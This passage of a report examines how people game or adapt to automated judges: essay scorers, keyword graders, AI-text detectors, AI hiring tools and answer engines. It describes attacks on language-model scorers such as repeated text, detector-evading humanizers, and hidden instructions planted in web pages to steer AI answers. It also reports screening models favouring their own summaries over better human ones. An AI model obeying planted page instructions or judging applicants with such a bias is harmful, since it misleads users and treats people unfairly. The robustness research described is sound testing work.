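Like the owners of web pages, students can improve their work as a whole or only the parts that the software measures. Researchers have mostly studied whether anyone can fool automated graders, and much less often whether students do. The answers can differ because experts with time and inside knowledge may find tricks that a student would not find during an exam.

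### Large tests that use machine marking

In December 2023 Texas began using an automated scoring engine for written answers in STAAR, its state school tests. The engine scores the answers first, and people then score at least a quarter of them, according to the Texas Education Agency. The developers trained the engine on 3,000 answers that people had already scored. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the agency would need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers that year, down from about 6,000 in 2023.

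After a redesign, the Texas tests had six to seven times as many questions that need a written answer, which an agency official said take "an incredible amount of time to score". The usual way to save money on marking is to set multiple-choice questions, so cheap automated marking may lead students to write more.

Some schools distrust automated scores. The Dallas school district asked the state to re-mark thousands of tests, and about a third of the scores went up, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. The district had good reason to pick answers that looked under-marked, so this doesn't show how often the automated grader is wrong. An academic quoted in The Austin Chronicle found the results worrying but not decisive evidence that machine marking lowers scores.

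Educational Testing Service (ETS) has used a program called e-rater to score essays since 1999. In 2008 it added e-rater to the GRE, its American test for graduate school applicants. ETS researchers recommended using e-rater only to check a human rater's mark. But *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports that by 2020 ETS stated on its website that the final mark was the average of the human's and e-rater's marks when they closely agreed. Pearson also uses automated scoring for the Pearson Test of English. Scores on English tests like this can affect whether a person gets a university place, a job or residency.

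### How the software reaches a mark

E-rater adds up its measurements of an essay, with weights learned from essays that people have already marked:

mark = w₀ + w₁ × organisation + w₂ × grammar + w₃ × vocabulary + …

According to Perelman, e-rater scores vocabulary higher when the words are longer and rarer, and scores the development of ideas by the number and length of an essay's sections. It doesn't check whether a rare word fits its sentence or whether a section follows from the one before it.

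An automated grader can predict human marks with very little information about an essay's content. In a 2010 study summarised by ETS, only two of the grader's features compared an essay's content with other answers to the same question, and both compared only vocabulary. On GRE essays that argue for a position, marks calculated without those two features had a correlation of 0.79 with a human rater's marks, compared with 0.74 between two human raters. Adding the two features raised the grader's correlation to 0.80.

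The ETS researchers concluded that human raters hadn't given much weight to content either. This goes further than the evidence, because a rater could care a lot about the quality of an argument without caring which topical words it used. NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* (2013), a statement by an American association of English teachers, argues that human and machine scores agree closely because testing companies train people to score like computers, for example by telling them not to judge whether information is accurate.

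Developers often build newer scorers by taking a language model already trained on a large amount of text and training it further on marked essays. The model learns to mark a whole essay without a list of features. It can therefore take account of how words fit together, but it can also pick up any other pattern that went with high marks in the training essays.

Length is one such pattern, because people who write well tend to write more in the time allowed. ETS examined GRE essays of 800 to 1,000 words and found that 35% of those arguing for a position and 74% of those analysing someone else's argument got the top mark. A scorer that rewards length will often give the right mark, as long as students don't pad their essays to score higher.

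### Experts who set out to fool e-rater

In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited people to trick e-rater before it marked any real GRE essays. The 27 participants included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own assessment specialists. They received a description of how e-rater worked, then tried to write some essays that it would mark too high and others too low. Two trained raters, who didn't know what each writer was attempting, also marked the 63 essays.

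The writers were much better at getting marks that were too high than too low. E-rater overrated 26 of the 30 essays they expected it to overrate, 20 of them by at least a point on a six-point scale. It gave lower marks than the human raters to only 10 of the 24 essays they expected it to underrate. The largest gaps came from essays that repeated the same paragraphs. E-rater also overrated essays with rambling or faulty logic that used relevant words and complex sentences. According to NCTE's summary, good essays lost marks when they had subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions.

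Some of these successes may not have needed a trick, because e-rater at the time gave fewer very high and very low marks than people did. Almost any deliberately terrible essay would therefore have got a higher mark from e-rater than from a person.

In an earlier study of ordinary GRE essays by the same researchers, e-rater's scores were within a point of human raters' scores 93% of the time. On the challenge essays, this fell to about 65%, while the two human raters were within a point of each other 92% of the time. As Goodhart's law predicts, e-rater's features were a much worse guide to quality once writers aimed at them.

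Perelman, who had directed writing programmes at MIT and is a longstanding critic of machine marking, built a program called BABEL with three undergraduates in 2014. It generates pages of nonsense from up to three keywords. A typical sentence is "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." They built it in four weekly meetings, and its essays got high marks from all four scoring programs they could access. Pearson refused to let Perelman test its scorer.

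Perelman then submitted 38 nonsense essays to a paid practice website where e-rater marked GRE essays. Sixteen got the top mark, and 14 of those had between 950 and 999 words. But the real GRE also had a human rater, and nobody can use BABEL in an exam room.

ETS researchers later built a filter to flag essays generated by BABEL. Perelman objects that the filter addresses a problem that doesn't exist, since students would memorise long words and pad their essays instead of running a program. An earlier ETS study found that replacing words with longer, rarer ones raised scores only modestly, but it changed just 5% of the words in each essay.

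### Newer scorers and repeated text

In *Calling Out Bluff*, Singla, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) tested five scoring models on altered versions of American high school students' essays. They added song lyrics, false statements or unrelated facts, deleted or shuffled sentences, and introduced grammatical errors, changing up to a quarter of each essay. They also asked people to mark some of the altered essays. Depending on the type of change, 69% to 92% of these people gave the altered essay a lower mark than the original.

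The models differed a lot. One neural network lowered its mark for more than 90% of the essays with added material, while another raised its mark for about half of them. An older feature-based model raised its mark for 83% of the essays after the researchers damaged their grammar.

Singla and colleagues also tried BABEL essays, and report that almost all the models gave them at least 60% of the available marks, but their figures show that two of the five models stayed below 60% on every question. The model that gave the highest marks averaged 53 out of 60 on one question. Its developers had trained it on shuffled and off-topic essays to make it harder to fool, but that evidently didn't stop it from giving high marks to fluent nonsense.

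In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring* (2025), Ravindran and Choi of ETS trained a language model called DeBERTa on 15,528 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. When tested on 10,356 other essays, it agreed closely with human raters, scoring 0.87 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then altered the test essays and had the model mark them again.

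| Change to the essay | Average change in mark, on a scale of 1 to 6 |
|---|---|
| Words in random order | −2.10 |
| Blocks of text in random order | −0.06 |
| Ten words typical of high-scoring essays added at the end | −0.09 |
| A short paragraph of grand but empty prose added at the end | −0.05 |
| Whole essay repeated once | +0.93 |
| Whole essay repeated twice | +1.28 |

Impressive vocabulary no longer raised scores, at least when it was unrelated to the rest of the essay. Repeating the text raised them a great deal, as it had in 2001. Nearly 80% of essays gained at least one point when the text appeared twice. Essays in the middle of the scale, where one point is most likely to decide whether a student passes, gained the most.

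Ravindran and Choi call the study preliminary. They used only one paragraph of empty prose and tested one model, much smaller and older than those behind today's chatbots. Repetition is also easy to catch with a separate check. In Texas, for example, if an answer is mostly duplicated text, the scoring engine sends it to a person, according to ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*.

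Chatbots make it easier for students working at home to produce the features that scorers reward. *AI-assisted Writing* (Hao, 2026) describes an ETS study in which e-rater gave AI-generated GRE essays higher marks than human raters did. The AI essays outscored human ones on language features even when their arguments were limited. E-rater had been trained on essays by people, whose polished writing usually came with better reasoning. A student can now get that polish from a chatbot in seconds, so it is much weaker evidence of the student's reasoning. Hao thinks this matters most for unsupervised work.

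### What students did on Edgenuity

The child who beat Edgenuity's keyword grader in 2020 first tried to answer properly. According to The Independent, the child's first history assignment came back within seconds with a mark of 50 out of 100. Dana Simmons, a historian and the child's parent, found the child in tears and worked out by trial and error how the program scored answers. After that, Simmons said, the child "went from an F to an A+ without learning a thing".

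Other students had found the same weakness. One used keywords when "completely clueless" about the answer. Another found keywords online but left them out of some answers to avoid attention. A student quoted in Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* (2020) called it "an easy way to get a good grade". This student usually took the keywords from the article or video the question was about, so they at least had to look at the material, though finding a word in an article takes much less understanding than explaining it.

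More than 20,000 American schools were using Edgenuity at the time, according to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*, but short answers were only a small part of the work. The reports come from a few students and parents, so they can't show how common the trick was. A child needed no technical knowledge to benefit from it, because someone who had worked out the rule could explain it in a sentence.

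### Memorised essays in language tests

Students can't look up keywords during the Pearson Test of English, so some memorise a template, which is an essay written in advance with gaps for words from the question. Forums, influencers and test-preparation companies promote these templates online. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Pearson tried to detect their use in answers.

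In one exercise, people read 4,000 answers twice and found signs of a template in about 71% of them each time. The two readings agreed on only 77% of the answers, partly because many test takers combined a template with their own writing, and partly because readers can't recognise a template until they have seen it several times. Samant and colleagues don't explain how Pearson chose these answers, so 71% isn't an estimate for everyone who takes the test.

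Pearson's first detection model compared answers with a list of known templates. In a test on 106 answers, it caught 32 of the 55 that relied heavily on templates and flagged none of the others. Once it was in use, the share of answers it caught fell steadily. Test takers had switched to new templates, while influencers warned that "the algorithm had changed". After each update to the model, the share rose and then fell again. Few studies follow adaptation in a real test over several months, as this one does, though Pearson removed the dates and percentages from its published chart.

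The advice online also changed, with more videos telling test takers that a template alone wouldn't get a high score, and that they had to answer the question, fill the template's gaps with more than single words and avoid mistakes. Following that advice requires some command of English. This change is the most encouraging result in the study, but it is based on what Pearson's researchers saw in videos, and they don't report whether the essays got better.

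Memorisation may also affect the GRE. On essays arguing for a position, e-rater's marks for test takers in China were up to 0.60 standard deviations higher than human raters' marks. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools there teach students to memorise long passages, which human raters recognise as slightly off topic but e-rater scores as well-organised prose. *TOEFL Gangnam Style*, from the test-preparation blog TOEFL Resources, quotes an ETS article in which raters said such ready-made text was common in essays from China.

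Another possible cause, besides memorisation, is that ETS's software overlooks mistakes that are common among Mandarin speakers. Perelman points out that it misses more than half of mistakes with "a" and "the", which would raise these speakers' marks even if they wrote every word themselves. On the other type of essay, e-rater gave African American test takers marks as much as 0.18 standard deviations lower than human raters did. Perelman thinks this is because e-rater is good at spotting non-standard verb forms.

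Students also write to a formula when people mark their work. Perelman cites a 1983 report that readers of placement essays at Brooklyn College found a whole batch that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The readers noticed the pattern at once, but Perelman expects a machine would have rewarded it. None of the essay-scoring studies described here randomly assigned similar students to write for a machine or for a teacher, which researchers would need to do to find out how much machine marking adds to formulaic writing.

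### Instant feedback and repeated guesses

An autograder can return a mark in seconds, and many courses let students resubmit. Suppose an assignment asks for a program that finds the middle value in a list, and a student's code passes eight of ten tests. The student could work out the right answers for a few short lists by hand and find that the code fails on lists with an even number of items. Or the student could change a line, resubmit and see whether the mark goes up. If finding the fault takes 20 minutes and a guess takes 30 seconds, the student can make 40 guesses in the same time.

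Both methods may end with the same mark and even the same code, but only the first gives the student practice in testing, which they will need when there is no autograder to report which cases fail. Still, a student who submits repeatedly but thinks about each failed test before trying again is using the autograder as a teacher would hope, and can correct a misunderstanding the same evening instead of two weeks later.

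Tutoring software that offers hints and checks each step can let students get answers without working them out. Ryan Baker and colleagues watched pupils use a mathematics tutor in American classrooms and reported in 2004 that a minority "gamed the system". These pupils guessed quickly until an answer was right, or asked for hints until the software gave the answer away. Pupils who often did this scored substantially lower on a later test than pupils who never did, even after the researchers allowed for what the pupils had known beforehand.

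That is stronger evidence of harm than the Edgenuity reports, because the later test measured learning separately from progress through the software. It still doesn't prove that gaming caused the lower scores, since pupils who find the material confusing may guess more and also learn less for other reasons. The harm probably also depends on which steps a pupil skips, because they lose little by guessing through a step they already understand.

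Instant feedback on essays could help students revise before a teacher sees the work. Perelman, who wants to keep machines out of final marking, sees "immense potential" in computers as aids to revision. NCTE's statement lists older research with mixed conclusions. One author argued in 1999 that a program could rate an essay's overall quality and leave the teacher more time to comment on its content. A 1995 review found that feedback programs concentrated on surface features and drew students' attention away from meaning. Language models can now comment on an argument as well as on spelling, so the 1995 criticism may apply less to newer tools.

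### Writing to avoid AI-text detectors

Many teachers also use AI-text detectors, which estimate whether an AI model wrote a piece of text. A high score can lead to an accusation of cheating, so even students who write every word themselves have a reason to change their prose. Students who simplify a sentence because they assume a detector would flag it are engaging in anticipatory compliance, like the freelancers who obeyed rules the platform may not have had.

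AI-writing detectors look for statistical patterns such as predictable word choices. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their text more predictable. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) cites a study in which detectors flagged over 60% of essays that non-native speakers wrote for the TOEFL, an English test, but less than 10% of essays by native speakers. A student who has heard this might try to use less common words.

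*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on academic abstracts and found that, outside science and technology, abstracts with longer words and more academic vocabulary tended to get higher AI scores. The detectors also often flagged abstracts that an AI model had only refined. A student who wrote a draft alone and used AI to make it clearer could therefore face the same suspicion as one who had AI write the whole thing.

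Students also can't be sure that a change will have the same effect on every detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native English writers with versions that professional editors had corrected. The same edits raised the AI scores from some detectors and lowered those from others. Across 13 detectors, the share of human-written texts wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100%. (Even 0% isn't necessarily a sign of a good detector, because one that never flags anything would achieve it.)

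Students who don't know which detector their teacher uses can do little more than guess how to change their writing. They could check a draft with a free detector, but the teacher's might give it a higher score. Folk theories can form easily under these conditions, since a student who drops long words and isn't accused will probably credit the change, even if the teacher never ran a detector.

Students who do use AI to write have an easier way to avoid being flagged, which is to run the text through a "humanizer" that rewrites it to look human. The one tested in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* brought the detection rate for AI-labelled text below 4%. Detectors may therefore put more pressure on honest students who want to write well than on students who are willing to hide their AI use.

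These three studies don't measure how many students change their prose or whether it gets worse. Researchers could find out by comparing essays from similar classes, only some of which were told that their teacher would use a detector. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* recommends that teachers who use detectors also look at drafts and revision histories and ask students to explain their work. Students who expect this would have less reason to make their sentences clumsier on purpose.

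## How people behave when an AI model judges them

Students who simplify their sentences to avoid an AI-text detector are guessing what it will flag. Job and university applicants who are told that an AI will assess them also have to guess what it looks for, because they rarely learn anything else about it. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that people in this position present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive. The researchers call this the AI assessment effect. Their evidence comes from 12 studies with 13,342 participants, most of them from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay.

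### Describing yourself to an AI

In a pilot study, Goergen and colleagues invited 1,861 freelancers on Upwork to apply for a real event-planning job. They told some that an AI would assess applicants and others that a human would. Applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The 278 applicants in the final sample averaged 4.41 with an AI assessor and 4.02 with a human one. This is weak evidence on its own, because the difference only just reached statistical significance. Freelancers also chose whether to apply, so the AI assessment may have attracted more analytical people.

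Random assignment removes that problem. In Study 3, 1,138 people rated how analytically they approach tasks twice, at least four days apart. In the first round, some were told that an AI would assess them, some that a human would, and some were only asked to describe themselves. The average ratings, out of 7, were 5.42 with no assessor, 5.60 with a human and 5.85 with an AI. People therefore adjust their answers for a human too, by about two fifths as much as for an AI (0.18 points against 0.43).

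The remaining difference between AI and human assessment is real but small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one facing the AI would have the more analytical score about 57% of the time. The people facing an AI also rated themselves lower on creativity, risk-taking, effort, and ethical and social considerations, but Goergen and colleagues treated these comparisons as exploratory.

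For the second round, everyone was randomly assigned an AI or a human assessor. Participants who switched from a human to an AI described themselves as more analytical, and those who switched the other way described themselves as less so. In the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), de Bellis warns that "we become what we believe AI wants to see". The second round suggests the change is less permanent than that, since people changed their self-descriptions back within days when the assessor changed.

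A small average shift can still affect who gets a job. If an employer wanted only candidates who scored above 6, 27% of participants would have qualified under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Some of them probably qualified by chance, because people rarely answer the same questions identically on two days. The figure also doesn't subtract people who would have qualified only under human assessment. An employer who noticed the higher scores could raise the cut-off. That would select the same people as before if everyone's score had risen equally, so lasting errors come from some people adjusting more than others. In a representative American sample of 1,166 people, Goergen and colleagues found that younger people adjusted more, but found no significant difference by knowledge of AI or attitude towards it.

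### Changing what people believe about the AI

Goergen and colleagues attribute the effect to people's belief that AI gives more weight to analytical ability than to emotion and intuition. In Study 1, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college and rated how strongly the assessor would favour analytical attributes. The average rating was 5.79 out of 7 for an AI assessor and 4.19 for a human one. But people who have just described themselves as analytical may give a high rating to justify that description, so the researchers also tried changing the belief.

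In these experiments, participants ranked eight attributes by how well each described them, and a good result could earn them a place in a pool of research participants. Four attributes were analytical and four were intuitive, so ranking one kind higher meant ranking the other lower. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they all come first, 26 if they all come last, and 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed.

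| Study | Participants | Median under AI | Median under a human | Median in a third group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,789 | 16 | 18 | None |
| 5a | 2,321 | 18 | 20 | 20, after writing why their expectations of the AI might be wrong |
| 5b | 2,370 | 19 | 20 | 21, after writing why the AI might focus on emotion and intuition |
| 6 | 2,330 | 18 | 20 | 19, when an AI assessed first and a human made the final decision |

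Questioning the belief removed the effect in Study 5a. In Study 5b, where the instructions described the belief as a misjudgement, the effect reversed, and participants presented themselves as slightly more intuitive than people facing a human did. This is good evidence that beliefs about AI matter, but it is weaker than the evidence from the other comparisons because many people quit when they saw the writing task. In Study 5a, 196 people dropped out of the third group, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left. The instructions in Study 5b may also have made people think about emotion and intuition just before they ranked themselves.

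Some employers tell applicants that an AI will assess them but a human will decide. Study 6 suggests that this roughly halves how much people adjust their behavior. All these effects are small, and the median among people who expected a human assessor varied between studies by as much as it changed when people were told the assessor was an AI.

The rankings and ratings are also only self-descriptions, so we don't know whether participants would think more analytically for an AI or just say that they do. The participants also didn't learn whether their answers had worked. Test takers in Pearson's English exam changed their templates after the detection software changed, and applicants who kept failing AI assessments might likewise stop stressing their analytical side. Applicants who stress it are gaming the assessment if the AI rewards analytical self-descriptions, but wasting their effort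 if it scores something else, such as empathy.

Evidence from real applicants is more limited. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 people who had played games when applying for jobs at companies that used software from Equalture. Those who suspected that an algorithm was more involved reported adjusting their behaviour more. But the correlation was only 0.12, so suspicion accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in how much people said they adjusted.

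### Writing captions for ChatGPT or a graduate

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) studied what people produced instead of how they described themselves. In November 2024 they paid 208 people in the United States to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs of everyday scenes, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. They told 105 writers that ChatGPT would judge their captions, and the other 103 that a graduate would. The judge gave each caption up to three points apiece for interest, effort and accuracy, and a caption in the top 30% for its photograph earned a dollar.

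ChatGPT and three graduate students then marked every caption, whichever judge the writer had expected.

| | Writers expecting ChatGPT | Writers expecting a graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
| Average time per caption | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| ChatGPT's average mark, out of 9 | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Graduates' average mark, out of 9 | 5.07 | 4.97 |

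The writers expecting ChatGPT were faster mainly because they pasted more. There was no difference in time among captions without pasted text, or among those with it. Pasting is a reasonable sign of outside help, though it doesn't prove that someone used an AI model. When asked directly, 13 of the 208 participants admitted using a tool like ChatGPT. Almog and colleagues also offered participants a dollar for correctly predicting whether detection software would flag any of their captions, and 29 predicted that it would.

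The difference in pasting may depend on a small number of people. It amounts to about 200 captions, which ten people could produce by pasting in all 20 rounds, and 26 participants pasted in at least 18. If one group had a few more of these habitual pasters by chance, that could explain much of the difference. The simple comparisons in the table appear to treat each caption as independent evidence, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

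The experiment also doesn't show which judge changed people's behaviour, because it had no group without a judge. The AI judge may have encouraged pasting, or the human judge may have discouraged it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) supports the second explanation. Workers in that experiment could change their answers after seeing an AI's recommendation, and they relied on it 14% less when a human resources specialist could see that they had relied on it. This made their answers less accurate, even though the specialist could also see how accurate they were.

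People seem to have written longer captions for ChatGPT because they misjudged what the judges preferred. Almog and colleagues think the writers may have expected graduates to prefer something short and polished. An extra 100 characters was associated with about one more point from the graduates but only half a point more from ChatGPT, so people wrote more for the judge whose scores rose less with length. They couldn't correct this because the bonuses depended on everyone's captions and nobody could know the results between rounds.

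### Did the captions get worse?

After adjusting for length, Almog and colleagues conclude that people wrote worse captions for ChatGPT. The adjusted difference was between 12% and 21% of a standard deviation, depending on the judge. Without the adjustment, ChatGPT scored the captions written for it 0.27 points lower, while the graduates scored them 0.10 points higher.

The adjustment subtracts the marks that the extra 22 characters would be expected to earn, which is about 0.22 points from the graduates and 0.11 from ChatGPT:

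graduates: 0.10 − 0.22 = −0.12

ChatGPT: −0.27 − 0.11 = −0.38

Both differences are now negative. But the choice of judge changed the length of the captions, so captions of equal length no longer come from comparable people. Suppose careful writers always earn 6 points and casual writers always earn 5, whoever the judge is. When the judge is a graduate, careful writers produce 230 characters and casual writers 210. When the judge is ChatGPT, each writes 20 characters more, which makes 250 and 230. Among captions of 230 characters, those written for a graduate then come from careful writers and earn 6, while those written for ChatGPT come from casual writers and earn 5. Quality seems to fall by a point, although every writer did equally well for both judges.

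Statisticians call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable. Random assignment made the two groups similar at the start, but it doesn't make the people in each group who wrote captions of the same length similar. The adjusted result does show that captions written for ChatGPT earned fewer marks than their length would predict, as one would expect if the writers were padding, but it doesn't establish that an AI judge made anyone's work worse. The same objection applies to comparing the groups separately for pasted and unpasted captions, because the judge affected pasting too.

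The unadjusted difference is more useful, because an employer who switched from graduates to ChatGPT would get the longer captions along with every other change. That difference is small, and its direction depends on whether graduates or ChatGPT marked the captions. The graduates' slight preference for captions written for ChatGPT came from two of the three graders, and disappeared when Almog and colleagues separated pasted from unpasted text. ChatGPT preferred captions written for a graduate in both cases. It was running GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, and a current model might mark the captions differently.

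One result suggested that people care less about pleasing a machine. Writers with a graduate judge said a high score would make them happier, apart from the money, than writers with ChatGPT did, averaging 4.41 out of 5 compared with 4.09. Employers may well accept a small loss of motivation, since marking all the captions cost $11.67 with ChatGPT and $6,480 with the graduates.

### Applying for a job through an AI interview

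Job applicants can also respond by dropping out. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps. When applicants only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did so. Of those invited to a live Zoom interview, 68% took part. Of those asked to record answers to set questions with no interviewer present, only 40% finished.

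Avery and colleagues told half of the people invited to a recorded interview that an AI would evaluate it, and the other half that the hiring team would. Completion was three percentage points lower in the group told about the AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. The results are compatible with no effect or with a fall of about seven points, but even seven points is far less than the 45-point fall from requiring a recording. In a separate survey of 606 people with suitable skills, respondents rated recorded interviews as less fair than live ones and thought that employers invited more applicants to them, which would lower each applicant's chances.

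Women were about five points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, and many of the best-qualified applicants dropped out too. The AI, however, scored women higher than professional recruiters did. Its scores were also at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who would have a new or more senior job a year later, according to LinkedIn profiles. So a woman who avoided the interview because she expected unfair treatment from the AI may have been avoiding the more favourable judge. (The software read only transcripts, so any effort to smile or sound confident for its benefit was wasted.)

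An AI can also conduct an interview without judging the applicant. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The experiment covered about 70,000 applications. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, and applicants knew this. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% picked the AI. Of those assigned to the AI, 5% ended the interview because they were unwilling to continue with an AI.

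In the group assigned an AI interviewer, 9.73% of applications led to job offers, compared with 8.70% in the group assigned a human. Applicants asked the AI fewer questions and gave fewer of the short signals, such as "uh-huh", that show someone is listening. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that they also spoke more directly and used fewer filler words. Perhaps people see little point in showing a machine that they are paying attention. But the AI also took turns more strictly and covered more topics, an average of 6.8 compared with 5.5, so applicants may have been responding to how it ran the interview rather than to its being an AI.

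Employers would worry if applicants had only learned to sound better. The revised version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), found no decline in the productivity of the people hired, which suggests that the AI brought out useful information. This experiment can't show how people behave for an AI judge, however, because a human decided in every case. (Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study.)

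These findings seem to conflict with the heavy dropout in Avery and colleagues' experiment, but a voice agent holds a conversation, while a recorded interview is one-way, and the applicants wanted different jobs in different countries. Conversation doesn't guarantee that people will take part, though. In two experiments reported in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), about 75% of applicants for junior technology jobs did not complete an AI interview that took 30 to 40 minutes and adapted to their answers. The researchers didn't invite anyone to an equally long interview with a human at that stage, so the length may have put people off more than the AI did.

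Aka and colleagues also found that the interviews exposed some inflated résumés. It is harder to fake a skill through half an hour of follow-up questions than to add it to a list. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who completed an interview had listed a required skill that the AI then rated "Not Familiar", its lowest grade. A human expert who checked 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements on whether the candidate had shown any proficiency. In the first experiment, recruiters who saw the AI's report picked candidates who passed a later human interview 46% of the time, compared with 29% for recruiters who saw only résumés and a résumé score. That difference is fairly uncertain, with a standard error of 8.5 points, and two of the researchers were affiliated with the company that makes the software.

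### Résumés that one AI writes and another reads

Applicants who use an AI model to write their résumés may gain an advantage when a model reads them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés from before AI writing tools became common and had several models write a new summary for each. A model then chose between its own summary and the original, without seeing the rest of the résumé. Xu and colleagues measured the bias as:

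share of choices for its own summary − share of choices for the other summary

After Xu and colleagues adjusted for length, tone and other measurable features of the writing, the larger models' bias toward their own summaries was 67% to 82%. A bias of 82% means that the model chose its own summary 91% of the time. These adjustments can't capture everything that makes a summary good, so the researchers also asked 18 people to compare some of the pairs. The models tended to choose their own summaries even when people preferred the original.

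The evidence that models favour their own writing over other models' is mixed. With the same adjustments, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's and LLaMA 3.3's, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and LLaMA 3.3 had little preference. Much of what Xu and colleagues call self-preference may therefore be a preference for AI-written prose in general.

In their simulation of hiring, candidates who used the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation, than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own summaries. But no simulated candidate used a different model, and any capable one might have helped as much, so the simulation doesn't settle the question either. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) also reports an advantage that doesn't depend on the candidate's quality.

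Xu and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 30% by adding two small models with little self-preference and taking a majority vote. This is less impressive than it sounds, because replacing the small models with two coin tosses would cut the bias to 41%. The coins would cancel out half the time, leaving the decision to GPT-4o, and would decide the vote at random the other half. They would dilute GPT-4o's good judgements just as much as its biased ones. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text lowered its bias only to 61%.

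The study tested models from 2024 but no applicants, so it shows what might help applicants, not how many have adapted. If current screening software has a similar bias, applicants have a strong reason to let AI write their summaries, which takes seconds. This could easily become an algorithmic norm, even among people who would rather write their own. Human readers may have the opposite preference. Almog and colleagues cite a study by Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott in which people evaluating applications to a non-profit marked down cover letters that seemed to come from ChatGPT. Applicants who don't know whether software or a person will read their application first can't tell which preference to write for.

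## How publishers and sellers write for AI answer engines and shopping agents

Investors use software to scan financial filings for good and bad news, so large companies can assume that both people and software will read what they write. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) estimated a company's machine readership from how often software downloaded its filings and how much of its stock belonged to investors equipped with AI. Companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process and used less language that algorithms score as negative.

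Better business news could also make a filing sound more positive, so Cao and colleagues looked at two years when the software for reading filings changed. In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that signal bad news in financial text, and in 2018 the language model BERT became available. Before 2011, companies had no reason to avoid a word just because it would later be on the list. Their wording changed around these dates, which supports the view that they were responding to machine readers.

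Some of these changes may help investors, since software makes fewer mistakes reading a clearly laid-out filing. But a company is gaming the software if it replaces a listed word with a milder one when the news is just as bad.

### From a question to a citation

AI answer engines, such as Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, write answers to questions and usually cite web pages. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing or altering content so that these systems cite or recommend it. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, Martinez (2026) reviewed 45 studies of GEO and related topics that had appeared by July 2026.

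An answer engine first decides whether to search the web at all. If it does, it retrieves a set of pages, ranks them and passes the top few to a language model, which writes the answer and cites some of them. The chance that it cites a particular page is therefore:

P(cited) = P(search) × P(retrieved, if it searches) × P(cited, if retrieved)

Martinez describes a study of Swiss queries in which ChatGPT searched the web in only about 42% of runs. Suppose 10% of searches retrieve a particular page, and ChatGPT cites the page half the times it is retrieved. The chance that a run cites the page is then 0.42 × 0.10 × 0.50, or about 2%. Even if the owner could get the page cited every time it was retrieved, the chance would rise only to about 4%.

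A writer has little influence over whether the engine searches. Retrieval depends partly on how well the page matches the question, and citation depends partly on how easily the model can find a usable answer in it. When the engine doesn't search, the model relies on what it learned in training, which no single page is likely to change much. (Some people also hide instructions to AI models in their pages, and researchers have shown that such text can change what commercial systems recommend.)

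Writers have trouble learning from experience because the citations keep changing. When researchers ran the same searches two months apart, only 18% of the pages cited in AI Overviews overlapped, compared with 45% of ordinary Google results. Citations also vary by engine. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites a test in which four live engines given the same prompts had very few citations in common.

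### The first GEO paper and what came after

Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term GEO in a paper first released in November 2023. According to Martinez, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the top five Google results for each of 10,000 queries and had it write answers. They then changed one of the five pages and measured its share of the answer, counting words near the beginning more heavily. Unchanged pages averaged 19.3%. Adding quotations raised the average to 27.2%, adding statistics to 25.2% and citing sources to 24.6%, while keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%.

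The increase from quotations is the main source of the claim that GEO can raise visibility by "up to 40%":

(27.2 − 19.3) / 19.3 ≈ 41%

This doesn't mean that 40% more people will visit the page. The experiment gave the model every page, so the paper couldn't show whether the changes helped an engine find a page. Pages also gained share at each other's expense. When pages cited sources, the page in fifth place more than doubled its share, while the page in first place lost 30% of its share. The experiment also didn't strictly require the added statistics and references to be true.

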